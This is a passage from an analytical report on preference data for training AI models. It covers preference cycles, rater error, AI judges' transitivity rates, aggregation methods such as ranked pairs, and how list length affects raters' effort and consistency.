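A rater with a perfectly consistent order can still produce a cycle by making mistakes. Suppose she prefers A to B to C but gets each pair wrong with probability e, independently. Her answers form a cycle if she gets only the A–C pair wrong, or if she gets the other two wrong and that one right. The chance is

$$(1-e)^2 e + e^2(1-e) = e(1-e)$$

An error rate of 5% gives a cycle in 4.8% of triples, 10% gives 9%, and pure guessing gives 25%.

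If errors alone explained how often InstructGPT's raters disagreed, the error rate would be 16%, and cycles would appear in 13% of triples. If the disagreement came entirely from raters having different but consistent rankings, there would be no cycles. An agreement rate therefore doesn't determine a cycle rate.

Raters make more mistakes when outputs are close in quality. In the earlier Bradley-Terry example, three outputs with scores one point apart produced a cycle 12.7% of the time. The rate falls to 2.8% when the scores are two points apart and to below 0.5% when they are three points apart. Cycles caused by error should therefore occur mostly among outputs of similar quality, where ranking two of them in the wrong order does the least harm.

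A developer can average out random mistakes by collecting more judgments of the same pairs. Repetition won't remove cycles caused by overlooking small differences or switching attributes, because the rater will tend to give the same answers again.

### Tversky's gambles

The psychologist Amos Tversky designed the classic experiment on cycles in 1969, using five gambles with slightly different odds and prizes. The first offered 7 chances in 24 of winning $5.00, the next 8 in 24 of winning $4.75, and so on down to 11 in 24 of winning $4.00. Participants saw the odds as a shaded part of a wheel, without numbers, so neighboring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. Tversky expected people to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbors, but the better odds when comparing the first and last gambles, because that difference in odds was easy to see. Someone who did this would prefer each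 gamble to the next one, but the fifth to the first.

*Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023), which reanalyzes Tversky's data, reports that eight people chose between all ten pairs of gambles 20 times each, over five sessions, with decoy choices in between. The repetition allowed Tversky to look for cycles in what each person usually chose. He tested for weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that a person who picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also picks A over C at least half the time. He concluded that some participants violated this requirement by more than sampling error could explain.

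If a person chose at random between two gambles 20 times, they would pick a given one between 6 and 14 times in about 96% of cases, so a strong majority at every step of a cycle is hard to attribute to luck. Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2011 with another 18 people. Researchers still debate which statistical test suits such data.

The experiment is good evidence that people's preferences can form cycles for a predictable reason, but it doesn't show how common such cycles are. Tversky designed the gambles to produce this cycle and selected the eight participants because an earlier session suggested they were prone to it. The gambles also had only two attributes, while a chatbot's answers differ in many ways at once. More attributes give a rater more chances to overlook small differences or switch criteria, but experiments with gambles can't establish how often raters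 of AI outputs do either.

### People comparing written answers

A researcher would measure how often a person's preferences form cycles directly by having that person judge all three pairs among three outputs, without showing all three together or filling in missing answers. Amidei proposes doing this for computer-generated text to check whether an annotator is consistent. It requires no repeated questions, whereas the usual check is to show the annotator the same items again later, which takes more time and may mostly measure fatigue.

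Amidei's paper illustrates the method only with made-up annotations, so it doesn't show how often human preferences form cycles. Amidei also considers the measure unsuitable for forced choices, because an annotator who guesses will still be transitive on 75% of triples. When annotators can mark ties, a guesser is transitive only 48% of the time (13 of the 27 possible patterns), so consistent answers are more informative.

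Amidei also suggests that once annotators have proved consistent on a sample, software could skip any comparison whose result follows from earlier answers. An annotator who has chosen A over B and B over C would not be asked to compare A with C. This would save time, but the rest of the dataset could not contain cycles, just as a set of rankings cannot.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) presents 1.3 million human preferences between pairs of long answers to questions. It reports how often AI judges violate transitivity on such answers, but not how often people do.

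Most of the dataset couldn't contain a preference cycle. At least 95% of it must come from a collection of Reddit and Stack Exchange posts, since the other two sources together contain only about 53,000 comparisons. Nobody compared those posts in pairs. Instead, one comment counts as preferred to another if it was written later but still has a higher score from readers' votes. Since each comment's score is a single number, preferences inferred from scores can't form a cycle. The comments also come from websites where people answer each other, so they are mostly evidence about human writing, not AI outputs.

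### AI judges

AI judges are easier to test because a researcher can cheaply ask them about every pair. Jahan and colleagues asked three models which of two answers was better, repeated each question three times, and took the majority response. They report violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

These rates are probably not shares of all triples. Jahan and colleagues treat a triple as untestable if the judge picks B over both A and C, or picks both over B, since the third comparison then can't produce a cycle. If they left these triples out of the total, a judge that guessed would have a violation rate of 50%, not 25%. If the labels A, B and C were also arbitrary, the three rates would correspond to cycles in about 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7% of all triples.

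That would bring them close to the results of Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*. They had four AI judges compare summaries from SummEval, a public dataset of machine-written news summaries. The judges saw eight summaries of each of 30 articles and compared every pair, which gives 56 triples per article. When judging coherence, they produced cycles in 0.8% to 4.1% of triples:

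| Judge | Triples with a cycle | Articles with at least one | Worst article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8% | 33.3% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% | 46.7% | 7.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.2% | 50.0% | 14.3% |
| Mistral-Small | 4.1% | 50.0% | 30.4% |

Gupta and Kumar conclude that a judge with low average inconsistency is still very inconsistent on a small number of articles. Mistral-Small fits this description best. Its percentages imply about 69 cycles, 17 of them from a single article. Llama-3.1-70B had about 13 cycles, spread over ten articles, with no more than two in any one.

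The paper calls the cycles "sparse noise" in one place and says in another that they are not random. Both descriptions can be partly right. The cycles aren't spread evenly over articles, but Gupta and Kumar report that they typically occur where the summaries differ only subtly in quality, which is where random error should produce them. Even Mistral-Small's 17 cycles on one article could come from random choices, since coin flips would produce 14 on average and 17 or more fairly often.

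Other reported rates are hard to compare with these. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, observed intransitivity in 10.8% of samples with Llama-3-8B as the judge and 7.6% with Llama-3-70B. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, report a far higher 67.96% for Qwen2.5-Max, but they measured the share of answers that belong to at least one cycle. One surprising judgment can put every answer in a cycle. If a judge ranks eight answers consistently except that it prefers the worst to the best, all eight count as non-transitive, although only 6 of the 56 triples form a cycle.

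Removing cycles does not seem to help much either. Gupta and Kumar reversed as few judgments as possible to eliminate all cycles, then compared the resulting rankings of the eight summarization systems with human ratings. Agreement stayed the same for two judges, rose by the equivalent of one pair of systems for a third, and fell by the same amount for the fourth. Yu and colleagues removed the judgments that caused cycles from a dataset, then trained judges on the rest. This cut the share of non-transitive answers from 64.28% to 50.50%, but raised agreement with people by only 0.6 percentage points.

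These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer judges may be more consistent. More importantly, an AI judge's cycle rate is a poor estimate of a person's, because some AI judges favor whichever answer comes first, and they don't get tired or bored. A person may be less consistent than GPT-4o because she skims, or more consistent because she knows what she wants from an answer.

### How consistent raters can produce a majority cycle

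A developer who pools judgments from several people can get a cycle even if every one of them is perfectly consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this in the eighteenth century. Take the three answers in the table of accuracy, clarity and length scores above, and suppose three raters each care about only one attribute:

- The accuracy rater's order is A, B, C.
- The clarity rater's order is C, A, B.
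- The length rater's order is B, C, A.

Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preference forms a cycle although no rater's own ranking does. Pooling rankings from different people can therefore create a cycle, but the cycle doesn't show whether any one of them is inconsistent. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these judgments would give all three answers the same score and predict that either answer in a pair has a 50% chance of being preferred, although each pair splits two to one.

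In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu and colleagues first consider three outputs, which people can rank in six ways. They drew random mixtures of these six rankings, and about 6% produced a majority cycle.

They then prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of outputs grows. In the simplest version, at least three raters each pick an order independently, and all orders are equally likely. The chance of at least one majority cycle among n outputs is then at least

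$$1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The paper doesn't give their values, but a simple argument shows why a bound of this form holds. With three raters and three outputs, there are 6³ = 216 combinations of orders, and 12 of them produce a cycle, or one in 18. If we divide a longer list into separate groups of three, each group has an independent one-in-18 chance of a cycle, so the chance that all of them escape shrinks exponentially. This gives a chance of at least 16% for nine outputs, 44% for 30, and 90% for 120. The true chances are higher, because most triples cut across the groups.

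Random orders describe raters poorly, since nearly all raters would put a correct answer about washing a wool sweater above one that recommends bleach. Liu and colleagues therefore prove a second version of the result in which some outputs are better than others. Each rater's order follows the Plackett-Luce model, where an output's weight is the exponential of its score. Under several assumptions, cycles still become almost certain as the list grows.

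The theorem's most important assumption is that the weights stay within fixed limits. If the best output's weight is at most ten times the worst one's, all the Bradley-Terry scores must fit within a range of 2.3 points, however many outputs there are. A long list must therefore contain many outputs of nearly equal quality. The theorem would not apply if the range of quality kept growing with the length of the list.

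The theorem also assumes that the number of raters stays fixed while the number of outputs grows. In this model, the majority of a large enough group would prefer whichever output has the higher weight, so if the weights are unequal, majority preferences over any given list would contain no cycles. The cycles therefore come from sampling too few people, unless those raters are the only people whose preferences matter. Liu and colleagues conclude that models trained with RLHF will fail to represent human preferences effectively, but the second theorem gives no reason to expect cycles in the preferences of a large population. People would have to disagree in a more structured way to produce those cycles, like the three raters who each care about a different attribute.

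The theorems also assume that each rater ranks all the outputs in a strict order, with no ties, incomparable outputs or cycles, so they cover only cycles that come from combining different raters' rankings. They assume too that raters choose independently, which is false if raters share instructions or training, since that would tend to make their rankings more alike.

A cycle may also do little harm if it leaves out the best output. Liu and colleagues give an example with four outputs in which three form a cycle but the fourth beats each of them, so a developer looking for the best output would still find it. However, they prove that such an overall winner becomes less likely as lists grow. With three raters, the probability falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of outputs, so making a list four times as long cuts it about in half.

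### How OpenAssistant merged rankings

Projects that collect several rankings of the same outputs have to decide what to do about majority cycles. OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to build an open chatbot, used a voting method. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 13,500 volunteers wrote prompts and replies and ranked the replies. People wrote most of these replies in the role of an AI assistant, so the rankings mainly concern human writing. Several volunteers ranked each set independently because the project's team thought preferences varied too much between people to rely on one person's ranking.

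The team merged the rankings with a variant of ranked pairs, a method that the economist Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987. For each pair of replies, it counts how many people prefer one to the other. It then sorts these results from strongest to weakest and adds them one at a time to a combined order, skipping any that would complete a cycle.

Suppose seven people rank three replies. Three rank them A > B > C, two rank them B > C > A, and two rank them C > A > B. Five people prefer A to B, five prefer B to C, and four prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. The ranked pairs method accepts the two 5–2 results first, then skips the 4–3 result because C can't rank above A if A is above B and B is above C. The merged order is A > B > C, although most people prefer C to A.

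This is a reasonable way to choose one order, since it overrides the narrowest majority. But if the three majorities are equally strong, as with Condorcet's three raters, the order depends on how the method breaks ties. Either way, a reward model trained on the merged ranking learns to score A above C, and nothing in that ranking shows that most raters preferred C. The released dataset gives each reply a merged rank, which looks the same whether the volunteers agreed unanimously or the method had to break a cycle, so studying disagreement requires the individual rankings.

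### What pairwise data can't reveal about groups

When each rater judges only one pair, the combined results may not show whether individual raters are consistent. Suppose two-thirds of answers favor A over B, two-thirds favor B over C, and two-thirds favor C over A. Condorcet's three groups of consistent raters would produce these figures. So would a population in which nobody is consistent because two-thirds of people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and the rest have the reverse preferences. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to have the same people judge all three pairs and record each person's answers.

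The same problem arises with a single pair. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices can't show why people disagree. If A and B each get half the votes, half the raters might always prefer A and the other half B, every rater might be choosing at random, or nobody might have a preference.

Asking each rater the same question twice helps show whether an even split reflects lasting differences between people or random choice. If the differences are lasting, two different raters will disagree half the time, but each rater will give the same answer both times. If everyone is choosing at random, both disagreement rates will be 50%. Saravanan and colleagues show that the gap between the two rates measures how much of the disagreement is lasting, provided that a person's second answer doesn't depend on remembering the first. They tested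 the method only on simulated data. Repeating questions doesn't separate random choice from hidden ties or incomparability. Separating them requires letting raters abstain.

Ties that people cannot report could account for much apparent disagreement. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, six people could mark ties, and the researchers analyzed the judgments of five of them. In 63% of the cases where two of these five disagreed about a pair, one had called it a tie and the other had chosen one of the two. Without a tie option, many of these cases would have looked like opposite preferences.

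A developer may also want to know whether raters fall into groups with different orders, for example to train a separate reward model for each group. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses four outputs to show how short lists can hide this. Suppose half the raters in one population rank the outputs A, B, C, D and the other half rank them B, A, D, C. In a second population, half rank them A, B, D, C and the other half B, A, C, D. In both populations, people split evenly between A and B and between C and D, and everyone prefers A and B to C and D. Anonymous rankings of two or three outputs would look identical. The only difference is whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D, which could be found by having people rank all four outputs or by asking the same person about both pairs.

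Some surveys describe rankings of more than two outputs as strictly necessary. Raheja and Pochhi report a result that pairwise preferences can't identify hidden types of raters and that rankings of three or more are needed. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes researchers' argument that pairwise labels can mix different groups' preferences in ways that nobody can separate without additional structure.

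How much "additional structure" is necessary depends on the model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, prove that if there are exactly two groups and each follows a Bradley-Terry model, pairwise data determine both sets of scores except in rare cases. This is possible because the model restricts how win rates within a group can vary. There must still be enough outputs. With four outputs, there are six win rates but seven unknowns: three score differences for each group and the share of raters in one of them. With five, there are ten win rates and nine unknowns.

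Li and colleagues state that groups following Plackett-Luce models can be impossible to identify unless the rankings contain at least twice as many outputs as there are groups (four outputs for two groups, six for three). This requirement covers every case, including the rare ones that Zhang and colleagues set aside. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, show that raters don't need to order the whole list when there are two groups, because each rater's top three in order is enough.

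In a simulation by Li and colleagues, a small language model trained on pairs did no better than guessing at sorting rankings into three or four groups, but it could recover the groups when trained on longer rankings. The simulated groups followed known scores, so the test gives little evidence about how distinct real groups of raters are. A developer can look for such groups without assuming a model or asking anyone to rank a long list by keeping rater identities and having each person judge several pairs for the same prompt.

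## How the number of outputs affects effort and error

Long rankings can reveal more about raters than pairs can, but only if raters still judge carefully when they have many outputs to compare. A developer who goes from four outputs per task to nine gets 36 pairs instead of 6, but the rater has more than twice as much to read and has to remember more of it.

### What a rater does with a longer list

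Suppose a rater has to rank nine answers of 200 words each. She could read them one at a time and insert each into a ranking of those she has already read. She compares the new answer with the middle answer in that ranking, then with the middle of whichever half it belongs in, and so on until she finds its place. This method, called binary insertion, takes at most 5 comparisons to order four answers, 21 for nine, and 37 for thirteen.

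Reading grows in proportion to the length of the list, so nine answers take 1,800 words. The work of comparing grows faster, because each new answer has to find its place in a longer order. If the rater remembers every answer, a comparison takes only a moment. If she has to reread the older answer each time, every comparison costs another 200 words:

| Outputs (K) | Words, reading each once | Comparisons, at most | Words, with rereading | Pairs in the ranking |
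|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 1 | 600 | 1 |
| 4 | 800 | 5 | 1,800 | 6 |
| 9 | 1,800 | 21 | 6,000 | 36 |
| 13 | 2,600 | 37 | 10,000 | 78 |

The forgetful rater reads 450 words per answer in a list of four and 769 in a list of thirteen. Long lists still look efficient because the number of words she reads per pair in the final ranking falls from 300 to 128. Judging 36 pairs on separate screens would require reading 14,400 words. Real raters probably reread less than she does when the list is short, since Ou and colleagues' participants spent about as long per news summary in lists as in pairs.

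The rater saves effort by not comparing every pair directly. With nine answers, at least 15 of the 36 pairs in her ranking follow from her other judgments, assuming her preferences are transitive. A single mistake can therefore put several pairs in the wrong order. Suppose she has ranked eight answers correctly and the ninth is better than all of them. If she wrongly judges it worse than the fourth answer and makes no other mistake, it ends up fifth, below four answers it should be above.

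She could catch the slip by comparing neighbors in the finished order. This takes at least eight more comparisons, and the submitted ranking doesn't show whether she made them.

### Skimming, position and the neglected middle

Raters can also save effort by reading less of each output. Gero, Swoopes and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, distinguish reading a text in order from skimming it for what seems important, and argue that people skim when they compare several texts. Because answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, raters who skim can miss an important sentence in what the paper calls a "wall of similar text".

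In one experiment, 24 people worked with 9 to 50 chatbot outputs at a time, and some hesitated to inspect so many. Highlighting the similarities and differences between outputs often helped them overcome this hesitation. Because the tasks were rewriting an email and spotting differences between models, the experiment doesn't show how much skimming harms a ranking.

As a rough calculation, suppose a rater spends the same total time on every task, so going from four outputs to eight halves her time on each. Suppose also that the error in her impression of an output is inversely proportional to the square root of her reading time. Halving the time then multiplies the error by √2, and she ranks an output with a one-point lead above its rival 67% of the time instead of 73%.

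A rater in a hurry may also favor an output because of where it appears on the screen. Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* by showing people pairs of AI answers in both orders. They measured how often people chose whichever answer came first both times, and how often they chose whichever came second both times. The higher rate was 20%. Random choices would produce about 25% for each, so the result can't distinguish position bias from guessing.

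Koo and colleagues also asked four AI judges to rank lists of four answers. ChatGPT returned a valid ranking 94% of the time and ranked the first answer it saw as best in 32% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. Alpaca, a much smaller model, returned a valid ranking 65% of the time and always ranked the first answer as best. These models are old, and their failures are weak evidence about how people rank. Developers can reduce the harm from position effects by shuffling the list for each rater, so that no AI system benefits from always appearing first.

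A third shortcut is to pick out the best and worst outputs and order the rest carelessly. This does little harm in a list of four, where only one of the six pairs is between middle outputs. In a list of nine, 21 of the 36 pairs are among the seven middle outputs. If a rater always does this, only 5 of the 6 pairs from a list of four and 15 of the 36 from a list of nine are carefully ordered, but the dataset records all of them.

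A developer could instead allow the shortcut and ask only for the top and bottom of the list. *Estimation of Stated Preferences from Incomplete Rankings* extends a Plackett-Luce-type model to such data, leaving the middle unordered. The model's predictions depend on which end the rater starts from. If output A has a score of 2 and outputs B and C both have a score of 0, the ranking A, B, C has a 39% chance when the rater repeatedly picks the best remaining output and a 41% chance when she repeatedly picks the worst. The developer would have to assume which end the rater started from, or tell her which to use.

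### Testing whether lower ranks are noisier

If raters lose interest as they work down a list, their later picks should contain more random error. A version of the Plackett-Luce model can represent this with a separate consistency parameter, λ, for each rank:

$$P(y_1, y_2, \ldots, y_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{\lambda_k r(y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{\lambda_k r(y_j)}}, \qquad \lambda_1 = 1$$

Here λₖ multiplies the scores when the rater fills rank k. When two outputs are left and their scores differ by one point, the rater picks the better one 73% of the time if λ is 1, 62% if λ is 0.5, and 50% if λ is 0. λ₁ must be fixed at 1, because doubling every λ and halving every score would leave all the probabilities unchanged. For three outputs with scores of 2, 1 and 0, lowering λ₂ from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of a fully correct ranking from 48.6% to 41.4%.

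To test whether consistency varies by rank, a researcher fits the model twice, once with every λ equal to 1 and once with all but the first free to vary. The second fit is always at least as good, so the question is whether it improves by more than chance would allow. The likelihood-ratio statistic measures the improvement:

$$LR = 2\,(\ell_{\text{free}} - \ell_{\text{equal}})$$

where ℓ is the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to all the observed rankings. If consistency is in fact the same at every rank and the sample is large, LR follows a chi-squared distribution with K−2 degrees of freedom, one for each extra parameter. For six outputs there are four, and LR exceeds 9.49 only 5% of the time. A large LR doesn't by itself mean that the lower ranks are noisier. They could be more consistent, or only the middle could be noisy, so the researcher also has to look at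 the estimates of λ.

Economists developed these models to study how people rank products. The models usually score each product as a weighted sum of attributes such as price and size. If people are equally consistent at every rank, the estimated weights should be about the same whether researchers use only first choices or full rankings. In practice, the weights often shrink toward zero as researchers include lower ranks. Hausman and Ruud (1987), among others, found this in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data*, and they proposed letting consistency vary by rank. Many researchers took the shrinkage as a sign that people find it hard to rank the options they like less.

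Nair, Bhat and colleagues argue in *On the Use of Probit Based Models for Ranking Data Analysis* that much of the shrinkage comes from the model. The Plackett-Luce model assumes a form of random error that makes raters slightly more accurate at the bottom of a list than at the top. For three outputs with scores of 2, 1 and 0, it gives the best output a 66.5% chance of coming first and the worst a 70.2% chance of coming last. A rater who is equally likely to overrate or underrate an output by any given amount would be equally accurate at both ends. Her lower ranks would look noisier than the model predicts, and the estimates of λ would fall below 1 even though she was equally careful throughout.

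Nair and colleagues demonstrated the problem by simulating people who ranked eight options with equal consistency at every rank. They generated 50 datasets of 500 rankings for each of four kinds of random error. For the three symmetric kinds, the standard model's weights shrank as the researchers added lower ranks. The weights in a probit model, which assumes normally distributed errors, shrank much less.

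They then applied both models to two real surveys. In one, 91 Dutch students ranked six gaming platforms. With the standard model, the likelihood-ratio test gave a p-value of about 0.075, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. Three of the four lower ranks were significantly noisier than the first at the 10% level with this model, but none were with the probit model. In the other survey, minibus operators in Hong Kong ranked four hypothetical buses that differed in fuel, price, range and other features. In these 903 rankings, the lower ranks were significantly noisier under both models, but the standard model made the difference look much larger.

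The Hong Kong result suggests that people's consistency can fall even within a list of four. The Dutch result is weaker evidence than Nair and colleagues claim. They say it very strongly implies that the shrinkage came from using the wrong model, but the probit estimates were also negative at every lower rank, and 91 rankings may be too few to detect a moderate decline. The probit model could also hide a true loss of consistency in a real survey, because its weights grew as lower ranks were added in simulations with the kind of errors that Plackett-Luce assumes.

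We can't tell from either model why a lower rank is noisy. A rater who has found the one correct answer about how to wash a wool sweater may have no preference between two answers that would both ruin it. In a forced ranking she has to order them anyway, so λ near the bottom would be close to zero however carefully she read.

These surveys also concern products, not AI outputs. Everyone in each survey ranked the same number of options, so the surveys can't show how longer lists affect raters. A rater could be equally consistent at every rank of a list of nine and still be less consistent throughout than she would be with a list of four.

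### Experiments that vary the number of options

Economists have tested the effect of list size directly in stated-choice experiments, where people choose between hypothetical options such as trips that differ in time and cost. They usually let the consistency parameter depend on the design of the task. Counting how often people pick the best option isn't enough, because that rate falls as options are added even if consistency stays the same. With two outputs scored 2 and 1, the better one wins 73% of the time. Adding an output with a score of 0 lowers the best output's share to 67%, and adding another with a score of −1 lowers it to 64%.

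DeShazo and Fermo (2002), in *Designing Choice Sets for Stated Preference Methods*, studied how the complexity of a set of options affects consistency. Caussade, Ortúzar and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the influence of design dimensions on stated choice experiment estimates*, varied the number of options along with four other features of the task:

- the number of attributes that described each option
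- the number of levels each attribute could take
- the range of those levels
- the number of choices each person had to make

All five features affected consistency. A later British study, *Effects of stated choice design dimensions on model estimates*, found that complexity may matter somewhat less than researchers had expected.

More options don't necessarily make people less consistent. A second or third answer can show a rater what to look for, such as a safety warning that the first one left out. If there are too many answers, the extra reading may outweigh this benefit. In *How many choice sets and alternatives are optimal?*, Chung, Boyer and Han (2011) varied the number of choices in a survey and the number of options in each to find the best combination. The best number for hypothetical trips or products wouldn't carry over to chatbot answers, because people can compare a few times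 and prices much faster than several pages of text. These experiments also usually ask for one choice from each set, so they don't measure the work of ranking the rest.

Caussade and colleagues found no systematic effect of complexity on willingness to pay, the money people would give up for an improvement such as a shorter trip. That makes sense if complexity only adds random error. Someone who chooses more randomly appears to care less about both time and money, but the ratio between the two stays the same. Likewise, if longer lists only made raters noisier, a reward model would learn smaller differences between scores but could still learn the right order, given enough data.

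A greater danger is that longer lists change what raters pay attention to. *Subjective choice difficulty in stated choice tasks* notes that features of a set of options can make a choice feel harder and lead people to rely on rules of thumb. If raters ranking nine answers judge by formatting instead of checking facts, the reward model will learn to give formatting more weight, and collecting more rankings of nine won't correct this. Participants in that study rated the difficulty of each choice. A developer could ask raters to do the same after each ranking and see whether reported difficulty rises with list length.

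### Choice overload

Choice overload is the idea that having more options can make people less willing to choose at all. The psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published the founding experiment in 2000, in which a grocery store displayed either 24 jams or 6. The larger display attracted more shoppers, but only 3% of those who stopped there bought jam, compared with 30% at the smaller one.

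Later reviews disagree about how general the effect is. In 2010, Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined the results of 50 experiments and found an average effect close to zero. In 2015, Alexander Chernev and colleagues argued that overload does occur under certain conditions, such as when the options are complex or people are unsure what they want.

Those conditions could easily apply to raters, but ranking outputs differs from shopping for jam. A rater usually has to submit an order to get paid, whereas a shopper can walk away, so overload would show up as errors or slower work. A shopper can also stop at the first jam that seems good enough, but a rater who finds an excellent answer straight away still has to put the other eight in order.

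If overload did affect raters, the standard models would perform poorly. In *Assortment Optimization under the Decision Forest Model*, Akchen and Mišić (2021) simulated customers whose preferences came from a sushi dataset and added an overload effect. The multinomial logit model, which uses the same formula that Plackett-Luce uses for the first pick, performed noticeably worse even when the overload was mild.

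### Ranking five translations

Machine translation has the longest record of people ranking computer-generated text. For years, an annual competition, the Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT), compared systems by having people rank five translations of a sentence. *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation* (Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues, 2011) analyzed the 2010 results. Raters saw the original sentence, a human reference translation and five outputs, which they ranked from 1 to 5, with ties allowed. Each screen contained three such lists. The organizers split every list into ten pairs and repeated some lists to measure agreement.

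The organizers reported agreement as kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Averaged over eight language pairs, kappa was 0.49 between different raters and 0.65 when the same rater judged the same pair of outputs again. The organizers assumed that chance agreement would be one-third, so two raters gave the same answer (one better, the other better, or a tie) about 66% of the time, and a rater repeated an earlier answer about 77% of the time.

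Some of those pairs were easy because they included the human reference, which the organizers had hidden among the outputs as a check on the raters. The reference won or tied 96% of its comparisons. Without those comparisons, agreement fell to about 63% between raters and 73% for the same rater. So even with only five outputs, raters changed their answers on about a quarter of the pairs of machine translations. This figure counts a change from a win to a tie the same as a reversal.

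Agreement also depended on sentence length. Without the reference, kappa between raters was above 0.4, a common threshold for "moderate" agreement, only for sentences of up to about ten words, and the median sentence had 20. Bojar and colleagues suggested showing fewer outputs at once or splitting long sentences. Every list had five outputs, though, so their data don't show whether shorter lists would have helped. If difficulty depends on the total amount of text, five sentences may be easier to rank than two essays.

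WMT stopped using five-way rankings as its main method in 2017. *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021) describes how the organizers had tested a different method the year before, in which raters scored each translation from 0 to 100. They adopted it because its results correlated highly with those of the rankings. Scores also show how good a translation is, while a ranking can't distinguish five excellent translations from five terrible ones. A system's standing in the rankings also depended partly on which competitors shared its lists. The high correlation suggests that the rankings were good enough to compare systems, even though individual judgments were noisy. None of the reasons for the change implies that people were unable to rank five translations.

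### Ranking thirteen answers

Koo and colleagues had six online workers rank answers from 13 AI models to each of 50 questions, for a total of 300 rankings. The workers had good records on the platform and had first passed a trial round with lists of five short texts. The researchers spread the 50 lists over five sessions to avoid overwhelming the workers.

Workers took 5.8 minutes on average to rank a list of 13 answers. That is about 27 seconds per answer, or less than five seconds for each of the 78 possible pairs. If they had judged every pair separately and spent 27 seconds on each of the two answers, a list would have taken 70 minutes. They earned about $1.05 per list before bonuses, so each pair cost a little over a cent.

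The quality of those pairs is harder to judge. Koo and colleagues measured agreement with rank-biased overlap, which is based on how many answers two rankings share in their top one, top two, top three and so on. Identical rankings score 1, and with the study's settings, two random orders of 13 answers would score about one-third. The six workers averaged 0.54, clearly above chance but far from complete agreement, and pairs of workers ranged from 0.47 to 0.69. Koo and colleagues call this a modest but reasonable consensus given the difficulty of the task, and they suspect that the size of the lists lowered the quality of the rankings.

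The study can't confirm that suspicion, because the workers didn't rank the same answers in shorter lists. In separate experiments with pairs, agreement was lower, between 0.39 and 0.50. But those experiments used different people, some of the comparisons included misleading or irrelevant information, and the researchers pieced together rankings from scattered pairs. The agreement measure also puts 86% of its weight on the top five places. Two workers could agree on the best answers and order the bottom eight at random without lowering their score much, yet pairs among those eight make up 28 of the 78 that a reward model would train on.

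### Judging one translation or two

Showing more than one output can also make judgments more consistent. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators judge news translations, nearly all of them by machines, in three ways. They marked the errors in one translation at a time, marked the errors in two translations side by side, or saw two side by side and just chose the better one, with ties allowed. The same three translators judged each translation in all three ways. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is also 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

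| Task | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| One translation, marking errors | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Two translations, marking errors | 0.251 | 0.359 |
| Two translations, choosing the better | 0.238 | 0.240 |

Agreement was low throughout, partly because Song and colleagues deliberately paired systems of similar quality. It was highest when translators saw two translations together and marked the errors in both. Seeing them together also raised the share of shared errors that translators marked in both translations, from 27% to 67.5% for Chinese to English and from 45% to 79% for English to German. A translator working on one text at a time can easily penalize a mistake in one translation and miss it in the other, which unfairly favors the second.

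Choosing the better translation without marking errors improved agreement much less, though Song and colleagues estimate that it costs about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time. They suggest that translators who don't mark errors have to weigh accuracy, style and other qualities in their heads all at once. In support, they found that agreement in the side-by-side tasks was highest for the shortest texts. If they are right, the problem should get worse with nine outputs, since the rater has more strengths and weaknesses to remember. Letting raters highlight errors as they read might then help more in long lists than in pairs, but the study didn't test more than two translations at a time.

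### Comparing groups of robot videos

Having people compare groups can also yield more preferences from each judgment. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that arranges video clips of a simulated robot by similarity. The user selects two groups of clips, removes any that don't belong, and says which group is closer to the desired behavior. Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning spent 21 minutes with this interface and 21 minutes with an ordinary pairwise one, in an order that varied between participants. Their goal was to teach a one-legged robot to move to the right, with height as the tiebreaker.

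On average, participants produced 86.7% more preferences with groups than with pairs. Because the researchers knew the correct reward for each clip, they could also count mistakes, which is rarely possible with chatbot answers. The error rate was 10.8% with groups and 12.8% with pairs. With ten participants, this difference is weak evidence that groups reduce errors, but it gives no sign that the extra preferences were less accurate. However, participants found the group interface harder to use, and one who did well with both described it as "more cognitively demanding".

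Comparing groups takes much less work than ranking everything in them. Suppose a user prefers one group of four clips to another group of four. A full ranking of the eight clips would cover 28 pairs, but the user's choice covers only the 16 between the groups, not the 12 within them. The software samples just enough of those 16 to include every clip, which here means four. When Kompatscher and colleagues tried using all the pairs between groups, the robots often got stuck in mediocre behavior.

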